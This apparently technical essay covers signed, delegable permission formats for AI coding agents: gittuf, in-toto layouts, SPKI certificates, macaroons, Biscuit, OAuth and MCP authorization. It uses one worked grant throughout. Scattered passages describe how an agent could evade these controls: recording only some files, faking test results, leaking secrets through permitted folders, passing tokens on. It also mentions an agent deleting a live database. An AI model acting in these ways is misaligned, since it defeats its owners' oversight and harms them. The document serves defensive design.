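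gittuf has some practical use already. According to the paper, several open-source projects have adopted it and Bloomberg is running a pilot. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced its promotion to the second of those stages at the Open Source Security Foundation, which hosts the project. For full protection, everyone who contributes to a repository has to use it, because a push from an ordinary Git user leaves no log entry.

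### The in-toto layout

in-toto is Latin for "as a whole". Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, tested the approach against 30 past attacks on the way software reaches its users. Such attacks often happen between steps, for example when someone swaps a file after the tests and before the packaging. In the terms of the official specification from in-toto (2023), the owner's signed plan is a layout, and the signed record of a step is a link. The specification has a special word, functionary, for the person or program that performs a step.

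The layout has an expiry date, an optional description in plain words, the public keys of everyone involved, and a list of steps. For each step, the owner sets:

- a name;
- the keys that may sign for it, and how many of them must do so;
- the expected command;
- rules for the files present before the step, called materials;
- rules for the files present afterwards, called products.

The layout can also list inspections, which are commands that the verifier runs itself at the end.

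A link contains the command that ran, its output, and a hash of each recorded file before and after the command ran. The verifier first checks the owner's signature and the expiry date. It then confirms that an authorized key signed each link and applies the file rules.

in-toto enforces the expected command less strictly than the other fields. If the recorded command differs, in-toto only shows a warning, because people often add harmless options to a command and whoever holds a stolen key can write any command into the record. If Ana enters `pytest tests/billing` and the agent runs something else, in-toto won't reject the work.

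Her layout needs three steps. In `checkout`, Ana records the repository as it stands at nine o'clock. The agent then performs `repair`, and her company's test server performs `test`. Shortened to the parts that matter here, the layout reads:

```json
{
  "_type": "layout",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
  "readme": "Repair the failing billing tests",
  "steps": [{
    "_type": "step",
    "name": "repair",
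    "threshold": 1,
    "pubkeys": ["AGENT_KEYID"],
    "expected_command": [],
    "expected_materials": [
      ["MATCH", "*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "checkout"],
      ["DISALLOW", "*"]
    ],
    "expected_products": [
      ["REQUIRE", "tests/billing/test_invoice.py"],
      ["MODIFY", "tests/billing/*"],
      ["MATCH", "*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "checkout"],
      ["DISALLOW", "*"]
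    ]
  }]
}
```

The `repair` step has no expected command because editing code isn't a single command. in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* also omits the expected command for a step that changes source code.

### How in-toto processes the rules

in-toto puts the recorded files in a queue and applies the rules in order. Most rules take files out of the queue if they meet a condition:

- `CREATE` takes out files that are new in this step.
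- `DELETE` takes out files that were there before and are now gone.
- `MODIFY` takes out files that were there before and now have a different hash.
- `MATCH` takes out files that are identical to those another step recorded.
- `ALLOW` takes out any file that fits its pattern.

Only `REQUIRE` and `DISALLOW` rules can make the check fail. `REQUIRE` fails if a named file isn't in the queue, and `DISALLOW` fails if any file that fits its pattern is still in the queue.

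Suppose the agent repairs `test_invoice.py`, leaves `test_tax.py` alone and also edits the billing source code, which Ana didn't allow. To keep the example short, take these three as the whole repository:

| Rule | Effect | Files left in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | `test_invoice.py`, `test_tax.py`, `src/billing/invoice.py` |
| `REQUIRE` | Finds `test_invoice.py` and removes nothing | all three |
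| `MODIFY` | Removes `test_invoice.py`, which changed inside the permitted folder | `test_tax.py`, `src/billing/invoice.py` |
| `MATCH` | Removes `test_tax.py`, which is the same as at checkout | `src/billing/invoice.py` |
| `DISALLOW *` | Finds a file and fails | |

Without the last rule, the forbidden edit would have passed. in-toto ends every list with an implicit `ALLOW *`, which accepts anything the earlier rules didn't match, so the `MODIFY` rule forbids nothing on its own. The specification therefore recommends ending every list with `DISALLOW *`. That rule also rejects harmless files, such as the cache files that `pytest` creates, so Ana has to allow them or leave them out of the record.

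These rules are finer-grained than a Codex profile, whose write permission includes creating and deleting files. Here the agent may edit existing billing tests but can't add new ones, because Ana's list has no `CREATE` rule. Deletion is harder to prevent, since a deleted file never enters the queue of products. `REQUIRE` protects `test_invoice.py`, but it accepts only a file name, so Ana would need a separate rule for each test file.

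The result also depends on an honest record, because in-toto's recording tool covers only the files the user passes to it, according to the current documentation. If the agent runs the tool itself and passes only `tests/billing`, its edit to the source code won't appear in the link. Ana can expose the omission in the next step by requiring the files at the start of `test` to match those at the end of `repair`. If the test server records the whole repository, its record will include a source file missing from the agent's link, and the final `DISALLOW *` will reject that file.

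For the same reason, the agent shouldn't sign for the tests. *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019) describes a "fake-check", in which someone with the right key reports a successful test run that never took place. By default, in-toto records whether a command succeeded but doesn't check it, so even an accurate link from the server isn't enough. Ana can add an inspection that reads the recorded result. The inspection could also run `pytest`, but then the agent's code would run on the verifier's machine, which would need a sandbox.

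### How much of Ana's grant the two formats express

Both formats provide the owner's signature and the agent's identity, which the permission files lacked. They have other gaps:

| Field | gittuf | in-toto |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Signed rules that lead back to the root keys | Signature on the layout |
| Agent | Its signing key | Its signing key, for a named step |
| Operations | Changes to files only | Creating, changing and deleting files; a wrong command causes only a warning |
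| File set | Files the agent may change | Files in the record, before and after |
| Task | A rule name, with no effect | A step name and a description, with no effect |
| Time window | None | An end time, which applies to the check and not to the work |
| Onward delegation | A trusted key can delegate | A trusted key can delegate |

The biggest gap is in limiting what the agent may read. Yelgundhalli and colleagues list read rules as future work for gittuf. in-toto's rules for materials describe what the record must contain and don't restrict reading. Ana's layout has to record the whole repository, including the deployment folder, to detect changes outside `tests/billing`. Neither format has a place to state that the agent may read only two folders or that it may not access the network.

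in-toto's expiry date is also a poor match for a time window. The verifier compares it with the time of the check, and a link has no required field for when the work took place. If Ana sets it to 12:00 and checks the repair at 12:30, in-toto rejects work that the agent finished properly at 10:00. If she moves it to 18:00 to leave time for review, the agent can work until 18:00 too. There is no start time at all, so work from 08:00 would pass. The date is meant for something longer: the layout in in-toto's own example lasts four months.

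The expiry date is also in-toto's only built-in protection against the reuse of old rules. If Ana signs a stricter layout at 10:30, an attacker can still present the first one until it expires. For protection against this, the specification refers users to The Update Framework, a separate system for distributing signed files.

Ana also cannot forbid the agent to pass on its permission. In in-toto, whoever holds the key for a step can sign a smaller layout instead of a link and assign the work to others. A step has no field to prevent this. Ana's file rules still apply to the result, so a second agent could change no more than the first. In gittuf, the agent could sign a rule file named `repair-agent` and add another key to it. Ana could prevent that by requiring two signatures, the agent's and her own, but then she would have to approve every change.

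Neither gittuf nor in-toto can distinguish a change that makes a real repair from one that deletes the checks. in-toto's specification explicitly excludes cases where a worker follows every step but introduces a flaw by mistake.

### When it is too late to reject a change

Rejecting a change afterwards is enough if the change itself is the only harm and nobody has used it yet. If the agent edits the billing source code on its own branch at 10:15 and Ana's verifier rejects the edit at 11:30, she has lost only some time.

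Gittuf or in-toto has to check a change before anything runs the new code. On many projects, though, test servers often run every branch as soon as someone pushes it, so the agent's code would run with access to the server's passwords before either tool had checked it. This is easy to fix by having the server verify the change first and run it only if it passes. Yelgundhalli and colleagues recommend this for systems that automatically publish a website whenever its source changes. An attacker used such a system to deface the Free Software Foundation's site in 2010.

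A later check can't undo a leak, and it may not detect one. If the agent sends the deployment keys to a stranger, no file changes, and every signature still verifies. If the agent copies customer records into a billing test and pushes the file, both tools will accept the change because it lies in the permitted folder. Ana may notice and have gittuf restore the old files, but gittuf does this by adding a new commit, so the records remain in the repository's history and in every copy colleagues have fetched.

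An action on a live system also has to be checked before it runs. Signed rules about repository files would not have prevented Replit's agent from deleting a database, because the agent accessed the database directly.

### Signed checks for AI agents in 2026

Several research systems from 2026 place a check between a coding agent and the shared repository. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), the agent works freely inside a container, and its pushes reach only a local copy of the repository. The user reviews them there and forwards the good ones. The container also restricts which outside computers the agent can contact, which prevents some leaks that a check on changes would miss.

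*TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that writes mathematical proofs about software. The agent can't open the main repository's files and can only run eight fixed commands through a gatekeeper program. The gatekeeper merges the agent's work once a review and automatic checks have accepted it, and signs a log of every check and merge. Because the gatekeeper alone holds the signing key, everyone has to trust it, much as they have to trust a forge without gittuf.

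*L3M* (2026) stores an agent's grant in a part of a Git repository that the agent never writes to. This separation would also have helped against gittuf's rollback flaw, which required access to the log that determines the current rules.

Other work borrows in-toto's signed records. *Assay* (2026) attaches signed claims, such as the result of a review, to the exact code they concern, so a claim lapses when that code changes. It compares such a claim to an in-toto link that covers the everyday cycle of editing and testing. Records of individual steps may be too coarse for agents. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that in-toto records who performed a build or release step on which inputs, but not the many intermediate states of the code while an AI assistant works on it.

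*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) uses signed evidence to control an action before it happens. To release software, an agent must collect signed statements from the test system, the code review and a security scan. A central service verifies all three before authorizing the release. Each statement carries the identifier of the request, so the agent can't reuse a test result from an earlier one. By contrast, in-toto's links are deliberately independent of any one layout, so that several layouts can share them. The paper's stricter scheme still depends on the central service being the only way to release software. If the agent also holds a password for the live system, it can skip all three checks.

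## Signed permissions that can be passed on: SPKI certificates and macaroons

gittuf and in-toto can't limit what an agent reads, because they check changes after the agent has made them. In an older group of formats, the agent holds the permission as a protected document and presents it with each request. The service that holds the files checks the document before it acts, so it can refuse to show a file as well as refuse to change one. A holder can also pass on part of a permission without going back to the owner, which suits an agent that divides a job among helpers.

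### The five fields of an SPKI certificate

Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, described a general format for signed permissions. One of the six authors was Butler Lampson, who had drawn up the access matrix almost thirty years earlier. Most certificates of the time linked a name to a key in order to show who someone was. A basic SPKI certificate links a permission to a key, and it has five fields:

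1. the issuer, which is the public key of whoever grants the permission;
2. the subject, which is the key that receives it;
3. delegation, a yes or no that settles whether the subject may pass the permission on;
4. the authorization, meaning what the subject may do;
5. the validity period, with an earliest and a latest moment.

The issuer signs the certificate. In SPKI's notation, the authorization field for Ana's grant could read:

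```
(tag (ana-repo (* set
  (read  (* set (* prefix src/billing/) (* prefix tests/billing/)))
  (write (* prefix tests/billing/))
  (run   "pytest tests/billing"))))
```

Here `prefix` matches every string that begins with the given text, and `set` matches any of the listed items. Each service defines words such as `read` for itself. Ana leaves out network access, so the certificate doesn't grant it.

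Two details could widen this grant by accident. SPKI treats extra items at the end of a list as further restrictions, so a shorter list permits more. Ana therefore has to write the command as one string, because if she wrote it as separate words, the certificate would also cover `pytest tests/billing tests/payroll`. The verifier also has to resolve each path before checking its prefix, because `tests/billing/../../deploy/keys.env` begins with the permitted prefix but leads to her deployment keys.

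### Combining two certificates

Suppose Ana changes her mind about onward delegation. She lets a lead agent share out the work, and it hands the invoice tests to a helper. The lead agent writes its certificate carelessly, with more reading access and a later end than it has itself. The verifier combines the two certificates as follows:

| Field | Ana's certificate | Lead agent's certificate | Combined |
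|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana's key | Lead agent's key | Ana's key |
| Subject | Lead agent's key | Helper's key | Helper's key |
| Delegation | Yes | No | No |
| Authorization | Read `src/billing/` and `tests/billing/`; write `tests/billing/`; run the billing tests | Read `tests/`; write `tests/billing/invoices/` | Read `tests/billing/`; write `tests/billing/invoices/` |
| Validity, 7 December | 09:00 to 12:00 | 10:00 to 13:00 | 10:00 to 12:00 |

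With I for issuer, S for subject, D for delegation, A for authorization and V for validity, the rule is

⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ = ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩,

provided that S₁ = I₂, D₁ is "yes" and neither intersection is empty. In words, Ana's certificate must name the lead agent's key and let it delegate, and the helper then gets only what both certificates allow. The combined period runs from the later start to the earlier end. If the lead agent's certificate started at 12:30, the periods wouldn't overlap and the helper would get nothing.

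For a longer chain, the verifier repeats the step, so after n certificates the last holder has the authorization A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. An intersection contains only what is in every set, so no certificate can add a permission that an earlier one left out. Passing on a permission in a form no broader than the original is called attenuation.

The chain begins with an access-control list on the verifier's machine. One entry gives Ana's key full rights over the repository, including the right to delegate. Delegation keeps this list short, which Ellison and colleagues illustrate with a firewall for the US Defense Department. A list of everyone allowed through would be huge, and the department would need further lists of who may edit it. With certificates, the firewall needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense, who delegates to subordinates, and so on down to an enlisted soldier.

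The working group behind SPKI disagreed about the delegation field. Some members wanted no field at all, because a keyholder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key or sign requests for somebody else. Others wanted a number that would limit the length of the chain. The original design had one, but nobody could predict the right length, and such a limit doesn't stop a holder from appointing a hundred helpers directly. The group settled on a yes-or-no field, much like Lampson's copy flag. Ana's original grant sets this field to "no", a restriction that gittuf and in-toto had no way to express. Her ban on network access helps enforce it, since an isolated agent can't easily sign requests for others.

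### Why SPKI gives permissions to keys

Ellison and colleagues reasoned that a program deciding on a request must check whether the requester has permission, but almost never needs the requester's name. Names also add a second party to trust. If one certificate gives a permission to "repair agent" and another links that name to a key, an attacker can get in by subverting either issuer. Someone might also pick the wrong "repair agent". A certificate that gives the permission directly to a key avoids both problems.

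But the certificate doesn't show who controls the key. Ellison and colleagues would keep that information separately, for logs or for tracing wrongdoers, and thought it needed less protection because an error in it wouldn't give anyone access. The certificate also doesn't show which model an AI agent runs or what its standing instructions are. The operator could change either and keep the same key.

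The verifier relies on its own list to establish that Ana owns the repository. The list is unsigned, and SPKI assumes that the machine's owner wrote it.

SPKI allows a name as the subject, but this weakens the ban on delegation. Suppose Ana gives the permission to "the operator's repair agent", a name that the operator defines with its key, and sets delegation to "no". The operator can still link the name to a different key and thereby hand the permission to another agent.

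Ana's certificate expires at noon. If she wants to be able to cancel it earlier, she has to name a key in the certificate that will sign statements about whether it is still valid. The verifier then rejects the certificate unless it has a current statement, so an attacker who blocks the statements locks the agent out. With gittuf, by contrast, a dishonest forge could keep a cancelled permission in force. Each statement has its own validity period. If one is issued at 10:30 for ten minutes and Ana cancels at 10:31, the agent can continue until 10:40. To avoid this delay, the verifier can request a fresh statement for every decision.

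### Why SPKI saw little use

SPKI's specification is classed as "Experimental", so it isn't an internet standard. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) write that online services made little use of SPKI and similar systems. The possible reasons they give are the computation that the cryptography requires, the need for coordination or public identities, and the complexity of the software. They don't say which mattered most, and they were promoting their own alternative mainly for its speed and simplicity.

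Their measurements do show a large difference in computing time. On their test server, one signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458 microseconds, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. A keyed hash of the kind macaroons use took 2.8 microseconds. The difference matters for a website that handles thousands of requests a second, but hardly for an agent whose model takes a second or more to choose its next step.

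Ana and her repository's host still have to coordinate, because her certificate is useless until the host defines what `read` and `write` mean and installs software to check them. Most services chose bearer tokens instead, which are credentials that work for whoever holds them, such as a browser's login cookie. They are easy to adopt, but a thief can use a stolen one just as the owner would.

### How a macaroon works

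A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. It relies on HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a text. Only someone with the key can compute the correct result for a new text.

The service that guards the files keeps a secret root key, K. It gives each new macaroon an identifier, id, and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id).

Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

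sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ).

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable text and only the last signature. Suppose Ana's repository server gives her a macaroon for her whole repository. Her software narrows it in six steps:

| Caveat | Text | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `time >= 2026-12-07T09:00Z` | sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, caveat₁) |
| 2 | `time < 2026-12-07T12:00Z` | sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, caveat₂) |
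| 3 | `operation in {read, write, run}` | sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, caveat₃) |
| 4 | `if read: path in src/billing/ or tests/billing/` | sig₄ = HMAC(sig₃, caveat₄) |
| 5 | `if write: path in tests/billing/` | sig₅ = HMAC(sig₄, caveat₅) |
| 6 | `if run: command is "pytest tests/billing"` | sig₆ = HMAC(sig₅, caveat₆) |

The agent receives the identifier, the six caveats and sig₆. When it makes a request, the server recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with sig₆ and tests every caveat against the request. If the server doesn't recognize a caveat, it refuses the request.

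A request has to satisfy all the caveats, which is why three of them begin with "if". If Ana had limited paths to `src/billing/` in one caveat and to `tests/billing/` in another, no file would satisfy both.

The agent can add a seventh caveat, because it has sig₆ and can compute HMAC(sig₆, caveat₇). To remove the sixth, it would need sig₅, which it never received and can't compute from sig₆. It can't change 12:00 to 18:00 in the second caveat either, since that would change every later signature.

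The effect is the same as in SPKI. If R is the set of requests that the original macaroon allowed, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies caveat i, the holder may make the requests in

R ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

A lead agent that adds `time < 13:00` for its helper gains nothing, because the noon limit still applies.

The caveats only restrict someone who doesn't have an earlier version of the macaroon. If Ana leaves her original macaroon in a file that the agent can open, the agent can use that one and ignore all six caveats. Ana also can't stop the agent from giving its macaroon to someone else. She can make a stolen copy less useful by adding a caveat that requires a fresh signature made with the agent's private key (proof of possession), but the agent could still sign for another program.

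### Caveats that another service has to confirm

The repository server can check the time and the path by itself. For other conditions, Birgisson and colleagues introduced third-party caveats, which require proof from a different service. Ana could use one to make her grant cancellable. Suppose her company runs a "stop service" that records whether each grant is still active:

1. Ana's software creates a random key, r. It encrypts r together with the condition "Ana's billing grant is active" so that only the stop service can read them.
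2. It also encrypts r with the macaroon's current signature, which the repository server can recompute. It adds both encrypted texts as a caveat and updates the signature.
3. The agent sends the stop service the text meant for it. If the grant is active, the service uses r as the root key of a second macaroon, called a discharge, with a caveat that makes it expire after five minutes.
4. The agent ties the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing their signatures together, and sends both with its request.
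5. The repository server recovers r and checks both macaroons.

If Ana cancels at 10:30, the stop service issues no more discharges, and the agent loses access by 10:35. The repository server doesn't have to contact the stop service and isn't told what the condition was. Step 4 prevents a fraudulent server from reusing the discharge if the agent sends it a request by mistake.

Third-party caveats need a service that is online throughout the job. Subramanian and Sengupta accept the same requirement in their proposal for AI agents. They say that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks it entirely offline, and they consider the extra delay of an online check acceptable in most cases.

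### Why a macaroon is not the owner's signature

The last value in a macaroon, called its signature, doesn't prove that Ana approved anything, because checking it requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon with whatever caveats they like. An auditor who later finds a macaroon for the deployment folder can't tell whether Ana asked for it or the server created it without her. To check it at all, the auditor would need K, and could then forge macaroons too. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that, compared with systems like SPKI, macaroons have "no real advantage other than their efficiency and ease of adoption".

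They also outlined a version with public keys. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, gave formal definitions of security for both kinds. Biscuit, a token format from the hosting company Clever Cloud, put the public-key idea into practice. As Biscuit's library documentation explains, each token is a chain of blocks, and each signature covers one block and the public key for the next. If Ana holds the root key, it works like this:

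1. Her software creates a temporary key pair. It signs the first block, along with the temporary public key, using her root private key.
2. The token she gives the agent includes the temporary private key.
3. To narrow the token, the agent creates another temporary pair and signs a new block and the new public key with the private key it received. It then replaces that private key with the new one before passing the token on.
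4. Any verifier that knows Ana's root public key can check the whole chain.

A helper can't remove the last block, because it doesn't have the private key that signed that block. The verifier needs no secret, so it can't forge a grant. An auditor can confirm that Ana's key signed the first block.

Biscuit also replaces free-form caveats. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes macaroon caveats as hard to work with, because each developer had to design a way to write and test them. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language. Ana's limits would read:

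```
check if time($t), $t >= 2026-12-07T09:00:00Z, $t < 2026-12-07T12:00:00Z;
check if operation("read"), path($p), $p.starts_with("src/billing/")
      or operation("read"), path($p), $p.starts_with("tests/billing/")
      or operation("write"), path($p), $p.starts_with("tests/billing/")
      or operation("run"), command("pytest tests/billing");
```

Ana can also seal a Biscuit token by replacing the private key in it with a final signature. Nobody can then add blocks, but the token still works for whoever holds it. Sealing may even give a helper more access than it needs, because the agent can no longer narrow the permission before passing the token on.

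The three formats cover Ana's grant as follows:

| Field | SPKI | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ana's signature | None; the server's secret key | Ana's signature, if she holds the root key |
| Agent | Its public key | Whoever holds the token, unless a caveat requires a key | Whoever holds the token, unless a check requires a key |
| Operations | Whatever the verifier defines | Whatever the verifier defines | Whatever the verifier defines |
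| File set | Path prefixes, separately for reading and writing | Any rule the server understands | Datalog conditions on paths |
| Task | No field | No field | No field |
| Time window | Start and end | Start and end | Start and end |
| Onward delegation | Yes or no | Can't forbid it | Can prevent narrowing but not handing over |

All three can express Ana's file and time limits, but a verifier can apply those limits only to requests it receives. An agent that runs under her account on her laptop could bypass the verifier. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest a layer in front of the file system that checks each request. The billing tests would have to go through that layer too.

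### Proposals for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals return to these designs because agents now delegate to other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls macaroons and Biscuit "a natural fit for delegation chains". According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, the CAPMAS system first matches permissions to the task, then uses macaroons to keep later agents within those permissions. Prakash (2026) reports in *AIP* that Google DeepMind researchers also proposed delegation tokens based on macaroons, but without an implementation.

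Other proposals emphasize the user's signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds a delegation token to an existing login standard. The user should sign this token, to ensure that they knowingly granted the permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta's tokens are closer to SPKI. The user signs a grant for one agent's key, that agent signs a narrower grant for the next agent's key, and the service checks the chain.

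Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. In its main example, a user's system allows a coordinating agent to search and send email for 30 minutes and spend up to $5. That agent adds a block that limits a specialist agent to search and $1. SPKI would trim an overly broad certificate to the permitted part, but AIP rejects an overly broad token, as does a newer system, *AGENTCAP* (2026). Trimming lets work continue after a careless mistake, while rejection alerts someone to an attempt to gain extra access. AIP also restores the numerical limit on delegation that SPKI dropped, with a default of three.

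Prakash found that AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a 2.7-second job, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model. In a test of six kinds of attack, AIP blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six kinds, but missed chains that were too long and delegations with no stated purpose, both of which break rules that AIP itself introduced. The test didn't cover an agent that misuses a permission it validly holds, which AIP leaves to other safeguards. A thief can reuse a stolen AIP token until it expires.

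The purpose field comes closest to Ana's task row. Every delegation must include a reason, and the verifier rejects an empty one. But the verifier can't check whether the reason is true, so it would accept "repair the billing tests" no matter what the agent was doing.

Attenuation also doesn't limit the combined total across tokens. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user lets a travel agent program spend $5,000, and the program lets a flight-booking agent spend $1,500. If the program gave four booking agents that same limit, each token would be narrower than the program's own, but together the agents could spend $6,000. AIP doesn't solve this, because its verifier doesn't add up what the agents spend. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the total before it acts. Ana's file permissions don't have this problem, because two helpers with access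 to the same folder can reach no more files than one.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out that a handoff between agents preserves permissions better than it preserves judgments. A signed chain can preserve what the user authorized, but not how confident an earlier agent was that a particular action matched the user's wishes, or why. Ana's helper would receive the right folders and deadline, but not the lead agent's reasons for thinking the tests were wrong and the billing code was right.

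## OAuth tokens and the choice of scopes from a task

Most online services chose bearer tokens over SPKI, and those tokens usually come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. Agents use OAuth to access mailboxes, calendars and code-hosting sites. The owner consents, but a server writes and signs the permission, usually in terms too broad for a grant like Ana's. A finer format exists, but someone still has to work out which permissions a job needs. Several research groups have tested whether software can do that.

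### How an agent gets a token

Suppose Ana's repository is on a code-hosting site that the agent reaches over the internet. Her ban on network access now has to apply to the commands the agent runs, since the agent itself must contact the site. Two servers take part. The resource server holds the files, and the authorization server logs people in and issues tokens. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, describe the usual exchange, which for Ana has seven steps:

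1. The agent asks the resource server for a file without a token. The server refuses and tells the agent where to find the authorization server.
2. The agent creates a random secret. It sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with its own identifier, the permissions it wants and a hash of the secret.
3. Ana logs in. A web page names the agent and lists the permissions, and she clicks "Allow".
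4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
5. The agent sends the code and the secret directly to the authorization server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 2.
6. If the two match, the server issues an access token.
7. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the resource server checks it.

The agent never receives Ana's password. A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret, which never passes through the browser. But the authorization server receives only the list of permissions the agent requested, not what Ana asked the agent to do.

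### What remains of the owner's consent

Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed, readable text. Ana's might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.codehost.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "repair-agent",
  "aud": "https://codehost.example",
  "scope": "files.read files.write",
  "nbf": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796644800
}
```

The first field names the authorization server, and `aud` names the site that should accept the token. The last two numbers are 09:00 and 12:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. For agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`.

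The authorization server signed this token. Ana only clicked to approve, and the only record of her click is an entry in the server's log, which an auditor has to trust. Kasselman and colleagues would require tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions. They also hold that a user's approval in the agent's own window isn't an authorization until the authorization server has turned it into a grant. This rule is sensible because the agent's software displays the window and could misreport the user's answer. Some payment systems go further and have the consent screen produce the user's own signature.

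At work, Ana may never see a consent page. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, declared stable in June (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*), lets an organization decide centrally which tool servers its staff can reach through their agents. Staff get those connections when they first log in, without approving each one. If the company owns the repository, its administrators are entitled to make that decision, but the record then shows the company's policy and contains nothing about Ana or her three-hour job.

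The time window also depends on the server. A token can carry a start and an end, but OAuth has no standard field for the agent or Ana to request particular times. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for a new access token after noon without asking her again. If she cancels at 10:30, the site will detect this only if it checks the token with the authorization server instead of just verifying the signature.

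### Writing Ana's grant in more detail

A scope such as `files.read` is a short label whose meaning the service defines. It typically covers every file in the account, so it would let the agent open `deploy/keys.env`. If Ana adds `files.write` so the agent can repair the tests, the agent can also edit the billing source code, because neither label is limited to particular files. A site could define a separate label for every folder in every repository, but few people could understand the resulting consent page. Ana would also need a label for the one command she permits.

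RFC 9396, an OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the labels with structured descriptions. The agent sends them in a field named `authorization_details`. Ana's grant could read:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "repo-files",
    "locations": ["https://codehost.example/ana/shop"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "paths": ["src/billing/**", "tests/billing/**"],
    "valid": "2026-12-07T09:00Z/2026-12-07T12:00Z"
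  },
  {
    "type": "repo-files",
    "locations": ["https://codehost.example/ana/shop"],
    "actions": ["write"],
    "paths": ["tests/billing/**"],
    "valid": "2026-12-07T09:00Z/2026-12-07T12:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "repo-command",
    "locations": ["https://codehost.example/ana/shop"],
    "actions": ["run"],
    "command": "pytest tests/billing",
    "network": "none",
    "valid": "2026-12-07T09:00Z/2026-12-07T12:00Z"
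  }
]
```

RFC 9396 defines `type`, `locations`, `actions` and a few other common fields. The other terms here are made up for the example. An authorization server must reject any unknown type, so Ana can't use this grant until her code host defines `repo-files` and `repo-command`, shows them clearly on its consent page and enforces them in its resource server.

The extension also has no general method for telling whether one set of details is narrower than another, so each service has to write its own comparison. An SPKI verifier, by contrast, can intersect any two certificates by a fixed rule. The agent's software also normally drafts the request. If the draft lists `src/**`, Ana has to notice the missing word on the consent page.

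### Recording both the owner and the agent

When an agent passes work to a helper, a further standard, RFC 8693, lets it exchange one token for another. It sends the authorization server a token that represents Ana and one that represents whoever will act for her. The new token can then name both. If the repair agent brings in a helper, the relevant part could read:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
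    "sub": "test-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
  }
}
```

The work is still done on Ana's behalf. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the `act` field nested inside it names the previous one. A resource server should base its decision only on Ana and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information for the log. Without the `act` field, the site couldn't distinguish the helper's requests from Ana's own.

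The authorization server attests to this whole chain. With SPKI or Biscuit, each holder signs its own handoff and can do so offline. Token exchange needs the server every time, so the server can narrow the permission or refuse it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a related format, the transaction token, for passing a request between the internal parts of a service. Each token covers one transaction with fixed details, so a thief who finds it in a log file can't use it to start another.

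| Field | Ordinary scopes | With structured details and token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Named by the server; no signature of hers | The same |
| Agent | Its client identifier | Its identifier, and those of earlier agents |
| Operations | Broad labels | Whatever the site has defined |
| File set | Usually the whole account | Path patterns, if the site has defined them |
| Task | No field | A site could add a description, which the server can't check |
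| Time window | The server chooses | The site could define a field for it |
| Onward delegation | No field | The server can refuse an exchange, but the agent can still hand over a bearer token |

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the servers that offer tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories. The protocol's rules therefore affect how narrowly many agents' permissions can be set.

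The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) dates from 28 July 2026 and replaced that of 25 November 2025. It makes authorization optional. A server that the agent reaches over the web should follow the OAuth rules if it supports authorization. A server that the agent starts on the same computer should take its credentials from its environment. If Ana runs a local file server under her account, the OAuth rules don't limit it.

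For web servers that use authorization, the main requirements limit where a token can be sent and accepted. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not forward the agent's token to another service. The July version adds a check on which authorization server sent a response. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick the agent's software into sending it an authorization code issued by another.

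These rules make it harder to misuse a stolen or misdirected token, but they don't narrow its permissions. The specification uses scopes such as `files:read` and has no standard field for a folder, a command or a task. Its list of supporting standards includes neither structured authorization details nor token exchange. In the July version's list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates Roots, a feature that let an agent's software tell a server which directories to work in. The recommended alternative is to pass directories or files as tool parameters, as resource addresses or in the server's configuration.

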